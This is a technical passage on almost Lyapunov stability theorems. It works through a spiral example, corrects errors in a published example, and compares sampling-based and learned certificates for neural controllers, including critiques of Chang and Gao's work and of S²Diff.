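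ε₂ = 0.00416 × 1.4 × 0.6008² / (186 × 2.236 × 0.0128) ≈ 3.95 × 10⁻⁴.

The disc's area is π × 0.01², or about 3.14 × 10⁻⁴, which is below both. The theorem therefore applies, and the disc takes up 81 per cent of the permitted area. Changing η would barely raise the threshold, since the best value, about 0.59, gives 3.93 × 10⁻⁴.

### Two corrections

The printed example sets ε̄ to the larger of the two thresholds, 3.95 × 10⁻⁴, but the theorem requires the smaller, 3.86 × 10⁻⁴. The error doesn't affect the conclusion here because the disc is smaller than both.

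The other error changes the result. The margin hε^(1/n) is M₁ times the radius of a ball of volume ε, so here it is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. The printed example instead multiplies M₁ by the tube radius γ_η and gets 0.0042. The preprint by Liu and colleagues also contains both errors.

| Quantity | Printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold ε̄ | 3.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.86 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Margin hε^(1/n) | 0.0042 | 0.02 |
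| Allowance for a temporary rise, gε | 0.00069 | 0.00069 |
| Starting condition | V below 0.9951 | V below 0.979 |
| Radius of the final disc | 0.7044 | 0.715 |

The printed radius also differs slightly from the 0.7035 that the printed margins would give. The corrected margins still fit inside the ring, because c₁ + 2hε^(1/n) + gε is about 0.53, far below c₂ = 1.

The faulty disc lies between V = 0.624 and V = 0.656, well away from both corrected levels. If a trajectory starts with V above 0.979, V decreases to that level at the full rate V̇ = −2V. By the theorem, V then falls below 0.511, and from there V̇ = −2V holds all the way to the origin. The system is therefore globally exponentially stable, as Liu and colleagues conclude.

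The theorem greatly overestimates how long this takes. At an area of 3.14 × 10⁻⁴, it guarantees a decay rate of only about 0.0033 over repeated crossings, which would allow a trajectory starting at V = 0.979 to take up to about 199 time units to reach V = 0.51. Actual trajectories cross the whole ring in less than 0.4 time units.

Liu and colleagues point out that the same conclusion holds with several such discs, all centred 0.8 from the origin. About 250 fit around that circle without touching, and the theorem would still apply with the same constants. Together they would cover almost 5 per cent of the ring, and every trajectory coming in from the outer edge would have to pass through at least one.

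### A bad patch can also be too small to matter

The proof also sets a lower limit on the size of a bad patch that lies away from the edges of D and in which V rises. Such a patch must contain a ball of radius ac₁/α. In the example this radius is 0.98/186, or about 0.0053, and the ball's area is about 8.7 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues do not calculate this limit, but it follows from their proof and constants.

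For any system with these constants, the almost Lyapunov theorem therefore adds to the ordinary Lyapunov argument only for patches with areas between 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.86 × 10⁻⁴. For a disc, this means a radius between 0.0053 and 0.0111.

Shrinking the patch does not necessarily make the theorem easier to apply. If the disc's radius is cut to 0.001 and s still falls from 1 to −0.01 inside it, the area becomes 100 times smaller. But s now changes ten times as steeply, which raises L₁ and α and makes the threshold about 90 times smaller. A bad set that covers a tiny fraction of D may therefore still be too large, because the allowed size depends on how sharply the dynamics change inside the set.

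The range also depends heavily on how fast V can rise. Suppose s is −0.1 at the centre of the original disc instead of −0.01. Then b is 0.128, still far below ac₁. But even with the best η, the threshold is only about 6 × 10⁻⁵, less than the new lower limit of about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵, so no patch in which V rises could meet the volume condition. The system is still stable because the rotation carries every trajectory through the disc in at most 0.0125 time units.

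### The same constants in more dimensions

In n dimensions the lower limit is χₙ(ac₁/α)ⁿ, where χₙ is the volume of the unit ball. The next table varies n, keeps all the constants of the planar example, and uses the η that gives the largest threshold for each n. The values are illustrative and calculated from the formulas of Liu and colleagues, who give no example above two dimensions.

| Dimensions | Smallest patch in which V can rise | Largest patch the theorem allows | Ratio |
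|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.14 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.21 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.04 |
| 6 | 1.10 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.87 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.79 |

In six dimensions the range is empty, so with these constants the theorem cannot cover any V that rises at points away from the edges of D. A bad ball of radius 0.01 is already about three times too large in three dimensions, and about sixty times too large in six.

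The reason is visible in the ratio of ε₂, the smaller threshold in every row from three dimensions up, to the lower limit. If β stands for b/(ac₁), and one ignores the term ηaM₁, which is small here, the ratio is

(χₙ₋₁/χₙ) · (L₀/L̄₀) · (1 − η)^(n−1) · (β + η)²/β.

A larger η helps the proof because the trajectory loses more V on its way into and out of the worst bad states. But it also makes the tube thinner, by a factor of 1 − η in each of n − 1 directions, so the tube loses more volume in higher dimensions.

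The ratio also depends on β, so the range is not always empty in six dimensions. Halving b to 0.0064 with the other constants fixed raises the six-dimensional threshold to about 1.7 × 10⁻¹³, which makes the range nonempty again. For small b, the best ratio falls roughly as n^(−3/2)/β, so the rate at which V is allowed to rise shrinks as dimensions are added, but not exponentially.

The small absolute size of the permitted patch is a greater practical difficulty. In two dimensions, the largest permitted patch takes up about 0.024 per cent of the ring. In six, it takes up about two parts in 10¹⁴ of the corresponding band. Anyone using random samples in six dimensions would have to rule out any bad patch larger than that.

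### Where the proof loses precision

Liu and colleagues describe their threshold as rather conservative and attribute much of the conservatism to the tube radius, which is only about a fifth of the disc's radius. Both thresholds are proportional to the tube's cross-section. The formula for γ_η uses the worst constants anywhere in D, so it underestimates how far a bad state is from the edge of the bad set. In the example, a state with V̇ = −0.6aV is 0.0040 from the edge of the disc, almost twice the guaranteed 0.0021. Liu and colleagues expect that a more careful analysis could improve γ_η, but that analysis might need more information about the dynamics than their theorem assumes.

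Liu and colleagues also suggest letting the tube's radius vary along the trajectory. States with higher V̇ have larger balls of bad states around them, so the tube could widen as V̇ rises and sweep out more volume. However, they found it difficult to get from a limit on path length to a limit on volume when the tube's width changes.

We can recover some of the loss without changing the theorem. With the sharper values L₀ = 1.57 and L₁ = 84, the threshold at η = 0.6 rises from 3.86 × 10⁻⁴ to about 5.0 × 10⁻⁴. A narrower ring helps more. The ordinary decrease argument already covers the states far from the disc, so the theorem is needed only for, say, 0.77 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.83. There c₁ is larger and M₁ smaller, and with η = 0.4 the threshold is about 1.1 × 10⁻³, more than three times the disc's area. The lower limit also rises, to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, so the threshold is still only about 5 times the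 lower limit.

Knowing how the system moves can help far more than improving the constants. The volume argument gives an upper bound of 0.054 time units for a crossing of the disc, more than four times the bound given by the rotation. Liu and Liberzon bound the crossing time directly from the rotation, and can then prove stability for a modified version of the spiral whose faulty disc has a radius of 0.1, ten times that of the original disc.

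## Bounding the bad set from samples

Applying the almost Lyapunov theorem requires an upper limit on the volume of the bad set, which random sampling can provide without locating the set. An engineer draws states at random from the region D, computes V̇ at each, and counts how many violate the decrease condition. Liu and colleagues suggest using the Chernoff bound to choose the number of samples, but they do not calculate that number for a specific case. Their spiral example shows that it depends heavily on how close the bad set's volume is to the maximum the theorem permits.

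### Clean samples

Suppose the violation rate is at least p. Each independent sample then misses the bad set with probability at most 1 − p, so all N samples miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^N, which is below e^(−pN). This is at most δ if

N ≥ ln(1/δ)/p.

If that many samples contain no violation, the violation rate is below p with confidence 1 − δ.

The violation rate is a property of V and the system, whereas the confidence concerns the random draw of samples, so raising the confidence does not shrink the bad set. A violation rate ten times smaller takes ten times as many samples, but raising the confidence from 99 to 99.99 per cent only doubles the number. The stated confidence holds only if the number of samples is fixed in advance. Someone who discards every batch with a violation and draws again will eventually get one without any, even if the bad set is large.

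When the samples are uniform over D, the violation rate equals the fraction of D's volume that the bad set occupies. In the spiral example, p is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, the fraction of the ring that the largest permitted patch covers. At 99 per cent confidence, ln(100) = 4.605, and N is about 19,100.

That test would fail about 98 per cent of the time, even though the faulty disc satisfies the volume condition. The disc covers 1.96 × 10⁻⁴ of the ring, so at least one of the 19,100 uniform samples would usually land in it. A test that allows no failures works well only when the bad set is much smaller than the theorem permits.

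### Counting the failures

The exact binomial bound allows for failures. If k of N samples violate the condition, the upper bound on the violation rate is the p that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(N, j) pʲ(1 − p)^(N−j) = δ,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples from N. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer when the true rate is p. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − p)^N = δ, the clean-sample bound.

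For the spiral, about 125 of 640,000 samples would fall in the disc on average. With exactly 125 samples in the disc, the 99 per cent upper bound is 2.40 × 10⁻⁴, just under the required 2.41 × 10⁻⁴. Because the count varies between sample sets, a test of this size would succeed only about half the time. About 1.5 million samples would raise the chance of success to roughly 90 per cent.

Chernoff bounds are easier to compute but less precise. One version says that the probability of k failures or fewer, when k is below Np, is at most

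exp(−(Np − k)²/(2Np)).

It needs about 1.1 million samples, compared with 640,000 for the exact binomial bound. The additive version, often called Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the difference t between the observed and required rates, and bounds the probability of a difference that large by at most exp(−2Nt²). Because t is only 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, it would need more than a billion samples. The exact binomial bound is the sensible choice when violations are rare.

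Choosing a better region reduces the number of samples needed far more than choosing a better inequality. On the narrow ring 0.77 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.83, the permitted area rises to about 0.36 per cent of the region, while the disc covers 0.10 per cent. About 4,500 samples are then enough nine times out of ten, and the test can pass with up to seven hits. But choosing this ring requires knowing in advance roughly where the bad set is.

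Sampling bounds the total volume of the bad set, but the theorem limits the volume of each connected component. In the spiral example, the 250 separate discs that the theorem allows cover almost 5 per cent of the ring, and no accurate count of violating samples could put that fraction below 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Using the theorem would require showing that the violating samples belong to separate components, which a count can't do.

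In six dimensions, with the same constants, certifying the permitted volume would take some 240 trillion clean samples.

### From samples to every state

With a Lipschitz bound, clean samples can support a conclusion about every state. In the spiral example, if V̇ ≥ 0 at a state away from the edges of the ring, every state within 0.0053 of it is in the bad set. That disc covers 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the ring, so at least one of about 85,000 uniform samples would land in it with probability 99 per cent. If all 85,000 are clean, one can conclude with 99 per cent confidence that V falls at every state at least 0.0053 from the edge, and the almost Lyapunov theorem is not needed there. The spiral itself would fail this test, because V rises near the centre of its bad disc, which 85,000 samples would hit about 17 times.

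A grid can prove the same thing with certainty. On a square grid with spacing 0.0074, every state is within 0.0053 of a grid point, and about 29,000 points cover the ring. If the decrease condition holds at all of them, V̇ is negative at every state in between. The grid needs fewer points than random sampling here, and the result doesn't depend on a sampling distribution.

In higher dimensions the advantage shifts to random sampling, though neither method remains practical. With the same constants in six dimensions, a cubic grid would need about 7 × 10¹⁴ points and random sampling about 2 × 10¹⁴. Both numbers grow exponentially with dimension because the ball around each suspect state fills a smaller share of the region. Random sampling avoids this growth only if a fixed bound on the violation rate is enough. In any number of dimensions, 461 samples without a violation show with 99 per cent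 confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent.

In *Data-Driven Stability and Optimality Certificates for Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, Montenegro, Leudo and Sanfelice apply the covering approach to systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. They train a neural network V to satisfy the conditions at the points of an ε-net, a finite set with a point within ε of every state in the region. They then use the regularity of V and the dynamics to extend the decrease to the states in between. They conclude that the system is stable "in a practical sense", because the argument does not hold close to the target.

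The dynamics need not be known. In *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data*, Tacchi, Lian and Jones (2024) start from a fixed set of measured states xᵢ and velocities f(xᵢ), together with a Lipschitz constant M for f. The velocity at any other state x must then lie in the intersection of the balls of radius M|x − xᵢ| centered at f(xᵢ). They look for a piecewise linear V that decreases along every velocity in this intersection. If they find one, V decreases for every system consistent with the data, including the real one. They choose this over a probabilistic guarantee to avoid any false positives. The method requires a correct M and a small, already known region of attraction around the target.

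*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) combines random samples with a Lipschitz constant to bound the violation at every state. For a robot arm with two joints, the problem has 10 dimensions and the error scales as the number of samples to the power −1/12, so ten times as many samples reduce it by only about 17 per cent. The paper reports that 10,000 to 100,000 samples still give an informative bound if training keeps the Lipschitz constant small, and says the bound should worsen only gradually for arms with more joints. That seems optimistic, because each joint adds five dimensions, giving an arm with six joints 30. If the exponent is −1/(d + 2) in d dimensions, as the 10-dimensional case suggests, ten times as many samples would reduce the error for that arm by only 7 per cent.

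### When V was fitted to the same samples

All the counting bounds above assume that V was fixed before sampling. A learned V usually violates this assumption, because training adjusts its parameters until the decrease condition holds at the training states. A flexible enough network can satisfy the condition at all of these states while violating it almost everywhere between them, so finding no violations in the training data may show only that training succeeded.

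The simplest remedy is to test the finished V on new samples. V does not depend on these samples, so the clean-sample and binomial bounds apply as before, however V was trained. If V fails and the engineer retrains it on the violations, the next test needs fresh samples. The confidence must also cover all the tests together. For 99 per cent confidence overall across ten rounds, each round can use δ = 0.001.

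A uniform generalisation bound avoids the need for held-out data by covering every V that training could have produced. If there are only K candidates, each with a violation rate of at least p has probability at most e^(−pN) of passing N checks. The chance that any of them passes is at most Ke^(−pN), so

N ≥ ln(K/δ)/p.

With a million candidates, the spiral needs about 76,500 samples instead of 19,100. Neural networks have infinitely many possible parameter values, so the theory replaces ln K with a measure of how varied the functions in the class can be.

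### Learning V from trajectories

In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) proved such a bound for learned Lyapunov functions and used it to derive a statement about stability. They do not know f, but they observe n trajectories from independent random starting states. They search a chosen class for a V that satisfies the decrease condition by a margin γ at every moment of every observed trajectory. The violation rate here is the probability that a trajectory from a new random start breaks the condition without the margin at any time.

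For a class with k parameters, and under smoothness and boundedness assumptions, the violation rate is at most of order

k log³n/(γ²n),

plus a smaller term that depends on the confidence. The bound holds for any V that satisfies the constraints, whether or not training solved a convex problem, so it covers neural networks with smooth activation functions. However, it contains an unspecified universal constant, which means that nobody can put in the numbers and read off a certificate. It shows how the error shrinks with more data. A network with 10,000 parameters would need far more than 10,000 trajectories before the bound told us anything.

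To get from a violation rate to stability, Boffi and colleagues assume that the system is incrementally stable, meaning that two trajectories starting a distance s apart are never more than β(s, t) apart at time t. The function β grows with s and does not grow with t. Suppose the violating starts occupy a fraction ε of the starting region X, and let r be the radius of a ball with that volume. Then every start whose ball of radius r lies inside X has a non-violating start within distance r. V falls at the full rate λ along the neighbouring trajectory, and the two trajectories remain close, so along the original trajectory

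V̇ ≤ −λV + Cβ(r, t),

where C depends on how fast V and V̇ can change. Far enough from the origin, −λV outweighs the error. V therefore falls at a slightly reduced rate at every state these trajectories visit, except in a ball around the origin with a radius of order √β(r, 0). (In the paper's printed definition of a violating trajectory, λV should read −λV.)

This is the neighbouring-trajectory argument of the 2014 almost Lyapunov theorem, except that incremental stability prevents the neighbours from separating exponentially. Incremental stability is a strong assumption. If β shrinks to zero over time and the origin is one of the possible initial states, comparing any trajectory with the one that stays at the origin already proves convergence. In that case the theorem shows that the learned V is good, but only for a system we already knew was stable. The 2020 almost Lyapunov theorem does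 not assume incremental stability.

This step also brings back the dependence on dimension. If X is a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions and β is proportional to s, shrinking the exceptional ball to radius ζ requires on the order of kζ^(−2p) trajectories. In six dimensions, halving ζ requires 4,096 times as many. Boffi and colleagues state that exponential dependence on dimension is unavoidable without more structure.

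Boffi and colleagues estimated the violation rate in their experiments from separate test trajectories instead of relying on the theorem. Their largest experiment simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot, recovering its stance after a random push under a hand-tuned controller. A trajectory counted as a violation if V failed to decrease as required at any of 199 steps. When V was trained on 50,000 trajectories and tested on another 10,000, the median 99 per cent upper bound on the violation rate was 1.11 per cent. This bound corresponds to roughly 80 violating trajectories in the test set, so V was not a Lyapunov function for the whole range of pushes. When the researchers held back a tenth of the 50,000 trajectories instead of using a separate test set, the bound rose to 1.99 per cent.

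They also learned a certificate that neighbouring trajectories approach each other in a system with six state variables. With 4,000 samples, the median upper bound was 5.85 per cent from a test set and 8.02 per cent from held-back data. These bounds are useful for comparing certificates, but they are many orders of magnitude above the volumes the almost Lyapunov theorem allowed in the six-dimensional calculation.

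### The scenario approach and switched linear systems

If the optimisation problem is convex, the engineer can get a sharper bound without held-out data. In the scenario approach, the engineer draws N random constraints and solves the problem subject to all of them. With d unknowns, at most about d of the constraints determine the solution, so the others serve as test samples, all of which the solution satisfies.

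Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues (2018), in *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems*, apply this to systems that multiply the state at each step by one of m unknown matrices. The choice of matrix at each step is also unknown. They observe N short runs of l steps from random directions and fit a quadratic V(x) = xᵀPx that shrinks along all of them. In n dimensions, P has d = n(n + 1)/2 unknown entries. The violation rate exceeds ε with probability at most

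Σⱼ₌₀ᵈ C(N, j) εʲ(1 − ε)^(N−j).

This is the exact binomial formula with d failures, so fitting d numbers to the samples loosens the bound as much as seeing d violations in a test of a fixed V. Showing a violation rate below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence takes about 1,000 runs without a violation for a planar system and about 7,500 for a ten-dimensional one, compared with about 460 for a fixed V.

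The classical result for convex problems does not cover their use of the theorem, because they compute the contraction rate in the constraints from the same runs. *Automatica* has since published a comment on the paper, listed in *Data-driven invariant subspace identification for black-box switched linear systems* (2022). Anyone who wants to use the exact constants should read the comment alongside the paper.

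A small violating set alone does not prove stability here either. Kenanian and colleagues give the example of a single diagonal matrix with entries 0.14 and 1.35, for which the state grows without limit unless it starts on the first axis. If we lower 1.35 to 1.0001, V = |x|² decreases in more than 99 per cent of directions, but almost every trajectory still diverges.

They get round this by using the linearity of the system. Suppose that in the plane one step multiplies |x| by at most 0.95, except in a fraction s of directions. In the worst case, the exceptions form two opposite arcs of the unit circle. The convex hull of the remaining points still contains a disc of radius cos(πs/2). A linear map sends the convex hull of a set of points to the convex hull of their images, so it sends this disc into the disc of radius 0.95. No vector can therefore grow by a factor of more than

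0.95/cos(πs/2),

and this is below 1 as long as s is less than about 0.20. The diagonal example does not contradict this. However close its second entry is to 1, more than 20 per cent of directions fail to shrink by the factor 0.95.

Kenanian and colleagues bound the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate over all sequences of matrices. The system is stable exactly when this is below 1. The bound is weakened because each bad direction might fail for only one of the mˡ possible sequences, so the fraction of bad directions can be mˡ times the violation rate. The bound also worsens when the level sets of V are elongated. The method permits a far larger violating set than the almost Lyapunov theorem does, but only because the system is linear between switches, and nothing similar holds for a general neural controller.

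Some stable switched systems have no quadratic V that works for all their matrices, so *Data-driven stability analysis of switched linear systems with Sum of Squares guarantees* (2021) uses polynomials of higher degree. *Black-box stability analysis of hybrid systems with sample-based multiple Lyapunov functions* (Banse, Wang and Jungers, 2022) uses several Lyapunov functions for systems that allow only certain switching sequences. *Data-driven control of switched linear systems with probabilistic stability guarantees* (2021) also designs the controller from the data.

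Fitting a neural network's last layer can be a convex problem, even though training the whole network is not. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) first trains the network by any method, then adjusts a small set of final parameters with a linear programme, to which the scenario bound applies. The samples for this second stage must be new, since the earlier layers depend on the old ones. The resulting guarantee is weaker than that of the paper's exhaustive method, because a violating set may remain. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) uses the same trajectories for training and for the guarantee. It bounds the probability that a new trajectory violates the certificate's conditions, and the bound holds with a separately chosen confidence.

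### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses held-out samples, but it ranks them by how badly they violate the conditions instead of counting failures. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) gives each held-out state a score equal to its largest violation of any Lyapunov or safety condition. A negative score means that all the conditions hold with a margin. If the N held-out scores and a new score are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order, the new score exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/(N + 1).

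The almost Lyapunov theorem needs a bound on the volume of the particular bad set at hand, and the conformal probability doesn't provide one. It averages over the draw of the held-out samples as well as the new state, so it merges the violation rate and the confidence into one number. For the spiral, that number falls to the threshold of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ after about 4,150 clean samples. But if the bad set had exactly the threshold area, 4,150 samples would all miss it 37 per cent of the time. By the binomial formula, bounding the volume with 99 per cent confidence takes 19,100 clean samples.

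*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) applies conformal prediction to whole trajectories over a finite time. It calibrates two bounds separately, and both hold together with probability at least 1 minus the sum of their error probabilities. The result still contains a term for the remaining violations, which, according to the paper, prevents us from concluding exponential stability.

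### Conditions on the samples

The samples must be independent, or at least exchangeable for conformal methods. States recorded along one trajectory are not independent, because neighbouring states tend to satisfy or violate the condition together. Boffi and colleagues therefore treat each trajectory as a single sample.

The violation rate also depends on the distribution that produced the samples, whereas the almost Lyapunov theorem requires a bound on volume. States sampled by running the controller concentrate where it usually goes. If some part of D is sampled at only a tenth of the uniform density, a bad patch there can be ten times as large as the measured rate suggests. If the samples never fall there, they give no information about it. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding* raises the same problem for a controller that is still learning, since a later version may reach states that earlier ones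 never visited. It adds uniform samples and samples chosen to provoke violations. The latter help find faults, but they can't be included in the count without a correction for how they were chosen.

Finally, each value of V̇ must be accurate enough to decide whether the condition holds. If f and V are known, V̇ = ∇V·f can be computed almost exactly. Recorded trajectories give only the average of V̇ over a short time step h, found by dividing the change in V by h. In the spiral example, V̇ can change at a rate of up to 416 per unit of time, so with h = 0.001 the estimate may be wrong by as much as 0.21. If the error is at most e, the estimate must lie below −aV − e to ensure that the condition holds. The spiral could not pass this test with a just under 2, because V̇ equals −2V outside the disc, which leaves almost no margin for error. The engineer would have to choose a smaller a or a much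 shorter time step, and measurement noise limits how short the step can be.

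## Almost Lyapunov conditions in training controllers

Sampling can test V after training, but V can also help train the controller. Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, appear to be the first to connect this idea to the almost Lyapunov theorem. They train a controller and a neural V together by reinforcement learning, in which the controller improves by trial and error in a simulator. They then map the states where V fails to decrease and use the theorem to argue that the controller is stable despite these states.

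### A critic trained on the Lyapunov risk

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a network that scores states, usually by predicting the reward that will follow. Chang and Gao add a second critic, V, which has no access to the reward. It is an ordinary feed-forward network with random initial weights, and they fit it by gradient descent on the Lyapunov risk, a loss from their earlier work on neural Lyapunov control. For N sampled states sᵢ, the risk is

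(1/N) Σᵢ [max(0, −V(sᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(sᵢ))] + V(0)².

The first term penalises negative values of V, the second penalises any rise in V, and the last pushes V towards zero at the target. A true Lyapunov function has zero risk on every sample.

Zero risk does not imply that V is a Lyapunov function, since V = 0 everywhere also has zero risk. Training can also reduce the loss just by shrinking V, because multiplying V by 0.1 makes the first two terms ten times smaller without changing where V violates the Lyapunov conditions. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* still trains on a Lyapunov risk, but adds a margin that makes V grow with distance from the origin, or uses networks that are positive by construction.

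The loss also encodes a weaker condition than the theorem requires. It is zero wherever V̇ ≤ 0, while the decrease condition is V̇ < −aV. States where V falls too slowly therefore add nothing to the loss but still belong to the bad set.

Computing V̇ from the gradient of V requires f, which Chang and Gao assume the learner does not know. The learner therefore estimates V̇ by finite differences, dividing the change in V between consecutive states by the time step Δt.

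Since f includes the controller, updating the controller changes V̇ and makes the old estimates out of date. The critic has to keep learning from the current controller's behaviour, and Chang and Gao acknowledge that this uses a lot of data.

### How V changes the controller

The controller learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. During training, the controller samples each action from a distribution that depends on the state. PPO makes an action more or less likely according to its advantage Â, an estimate of how much more reward the action brings than the average action in that state. PPO also limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing these probabilities.

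Chang and Gao replace Â with

(1 − β)Â + β min(0, −V̇),

where β is a weight between 0 and 1. If V rises, the second term is negative and counts against the action. If V falls, the term is zero, so a faster fall earns no extra credit. Suppose that β = 0.5 and that an action has Â = 2 but makes V rise at a rate of 3. Its modified advantage is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so PPO makes the action less likely even though it brought more reward than average. Chang and Gao also tried adjusting β during training, but noticed little difference.

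### Results in simulation

Chang and Gao compare their method with ordinary PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC, another standard algorithm) and Lyapunov-based actor-critic (LAC), which builds V from a cost function designed for stability. They present the results as plots, without success rates or tracking errors, so we can compare the methods only qualitatively.

| Task | State variables | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
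| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Their method and LAC reach the upright position directly; with SAC and PPO the pendulum first falls and swings round |
| Car following a path | 4 | All methods succeed on the training path; theirs also does well on a path it has not seen |
| Quadrotor following a horizontal path | 12 | Their method learns to track the path; LAC fails to learn a working controller |
| Hopper and Walker, two simulated legged robots | not given | Over five random seeds, their method usually learns faster than PPO and about as fast as SAC, with better posture |

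They attribute the car's success on the new path to the region of attraction they found with V. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the path's curvature affects how the errors change but is not one of the four state variables, which are the target speed, the actual speed, the heading error and the distance from the path. A new path therefore means a different f, which a check of V on the training path does not cover.

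For the pendulum, they sample V̇ on a uniform grid of angles and angular velocities and check whether the decrease condition holds at the centre of each cell. With their own critic, they find a sublevel set containing only a few violating cells, which lie close to the upright position. LAC's critic satisfies the condition over a wider area but has more violations near the target. A V fitted to the PPO controller has so many violations that no suitable region exists.

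The fourth map uses the same controller as the first, but replaces the learned V with a quadratic function from the linearised pendulum. This V fails the check. Since the controller is the same, the extra violations come from the choice of V.

### Checking the theorem's hypotheses

Chang and Gao restate the almost Lyapunov theorem as their Proposition 1, but leave out the non-vanishing condition. The proposition promises only that some volume threshold exists, and does not mention the minimum speed on which that threshold depends. (There is also a misprint. The proposition imposes the decrease condition on the part of Ω outside the band B, which is empty, when it should be the part of B outside Ω.)

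The missing condition matters for a learned controller because a neural network may create extra equilibria by accident. For example, its motor torque may exactly balance gravity and hold a pendulum still at a slight tilt. *PolarNet* (2026) gives a one-dimensional example with V = x² + sin²(πx), whose slope is zero at x ≈ 0.56 and x ≈ 0.90 as well as at the origin. If the learned control input is zero at either nonzero point, the system stays there.

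At a point where the gradient of V is zero, V̇ is zero whatever the controller does. If V is an unrestricted network, it can therefore have bad patches that controller training cannot remove. It can also have a second local minimum away from the target. If V is below c₁ there, the inner sublevel set includes a region around that minimum, and the theorem allows trajectories to end up in it. Anyone using such a V has to check that the inner sublevel set is a single region around the target.

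The other hypotheses are also unchecked in part or in full.

| What the theorem needs | What Chang and Gao provide |
|---|---|
| f is Lipschitz | Assumed |
| The gradient of V is Lipschitz | V is assumed only to be continuously differentiable |
| f ≠ 0 throughout the band | Omitted |
| b < ac₁ | Stated, with no values for a, b or c₁ |
| Every component of the bad set is smaller than ε̄ | Few red cells on a map; no component volumes and no ε̄ |
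| V̇ is accurate at the grid points | Finite differences with no error bound |
| The condition holds between grid points | Grid spacing based on a Lipschitz constant, whose value they do not report |

Their experiments therefore show that the controllers worked in simulation and that V decreased at most of the sampled states. They do not prove that the theorem applies to any of the tasks. They leave improving the validation step for future work.

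A grid could in principle supply much of what is missing. V̇ changes at a rate of at most αL̄₀ along a trajectory, so the finite-difference estimate is wrong by at most e = αL̄₀Δt/2. If the corners of a cell lie a distance ρ from its centre, the decrease condition holds throughout the cell when the estimate is below

−aV − e − (α + aM₁)ρ.

The cells that fail this test contain the entire bad set. Joining neighbouring failed cells gives an upper bound on the volume of each connected component of the bad set, which counting random samples cannot provide. The recorded transitions also show how fast the state moves, so the same grid could provide a lower bound on L₀.

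The cells would have to be small. In the spiral example, a single failing square cell exceeds the permitted area if its sides are longer than about 0.02. For the quadrotor, ten cells along each of the twelve axes would make a trillion cells. Chang and Gao report that the almost Lyapunov conditions hold inside a level set for this task, but do not explain how they covered the twelve-dimensional space.

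The Lipschitz constants are also hard to bound when f is unknown, because finitely many transitions give only a lower bound. An upper bound has to come from knowledge of the machine. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) computes a one-sided Lipschitz constant from known equations. The derivatives of f in that paper vary linearly with the state, so checking the corners of a box gives the exact constant, about 0.58 in one planar example. The verifier uses this constant to set how finely it divides the region, and takes longer as the system becomes more nonlinear.

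If the pendulum's few red cells all lie below the level c₁, the almost Lyapunov theorem isn't needed. The ordinary Lyapunov argument already shows that trajectories come down to that level, provided the check also covers the states between grid points. The theorem matters only if some violations lie inside the band, and whether it applies then depends on the size of the threshold.

### S²Diff: sampling whole trajectories

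*Safe and Stable Control via Lyapunov-Guided Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Tang and Yang, 2025) applies the idea to a controller that plans several steps ahead. The method, S²Diff, assumes that f is known. Its V must also satisfy V ≤ c at every safe state and V > c at every unsafe one.

S²Diff plans by a diffusion process, which starts from random control sequences and removes the noise in stages. At each stage it moves towards sequences with a higher weight. The weight is a product of three factors, for safety, stability and cost. The stability factor is

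exp(−(1/γ₂) Σₜ max(0, V̇(xₜ) + λV(xₜ))²),

where λ is the required rate of decrease, the counterpart of a. Violations reduce a sequence's weight without ruling it out, and a smaller γ₂ makes the penalty harsher. The diffusion process contains no trained network. The only network is V, and training alternates between sampling trajectories under the current V and using them to refit V. The loss for V penalises violations of the decrease condition twice, once with the exact derivative and once with the change over a time step.

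Cheng and colleagues test S²Diff on eight tasks with 2 to 16 state variables. They compare it with rCLBF-QP, which solves a small optimisation problem at each step using a learned V; with model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short plan; and with MBD, which plans by diffusion without V. The averages below cover seven tasks, four of which have a safety requirement.

| Method | Safe runs | Final distance from target | Computing time |
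|---|---|---|---|
| rCLBF-QP | 78.75% | 0.384 | 10 ms |
| MPC | 66.25% | 0.501 | 250 ms |
| MBD | 73.75% | 0.954 | 123 ms |
| S²Diff | 98.75% | 0.226 | 46 ms |

MPC ends closer to the target than S²Diff with a skidding car (0.15 against 0.51), and rCLBF-QP does so with a Segway (0.11 against 0.23). rCLBF-QP is unsuitable for the eighth task, a simulated F-16 fighter with 16 state variables, because the control inputs enter the equations nonlinearly. On this task, both S²Diff and MBD stay safe in every run, and S²Diff ends closer to the target.

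Each safety rate comes from only 20 starting states. Even when all 20 runs are safe, the clean-sample bound shows only, with 99 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 21 per cent of starting states are unsafe.

### S²Diff's stability theorem

Cheng and colleagues also state a theorem. It assumes that the decrease condition holds outside a connected set Ω of volume less than ε, and concludes that, almost surely,

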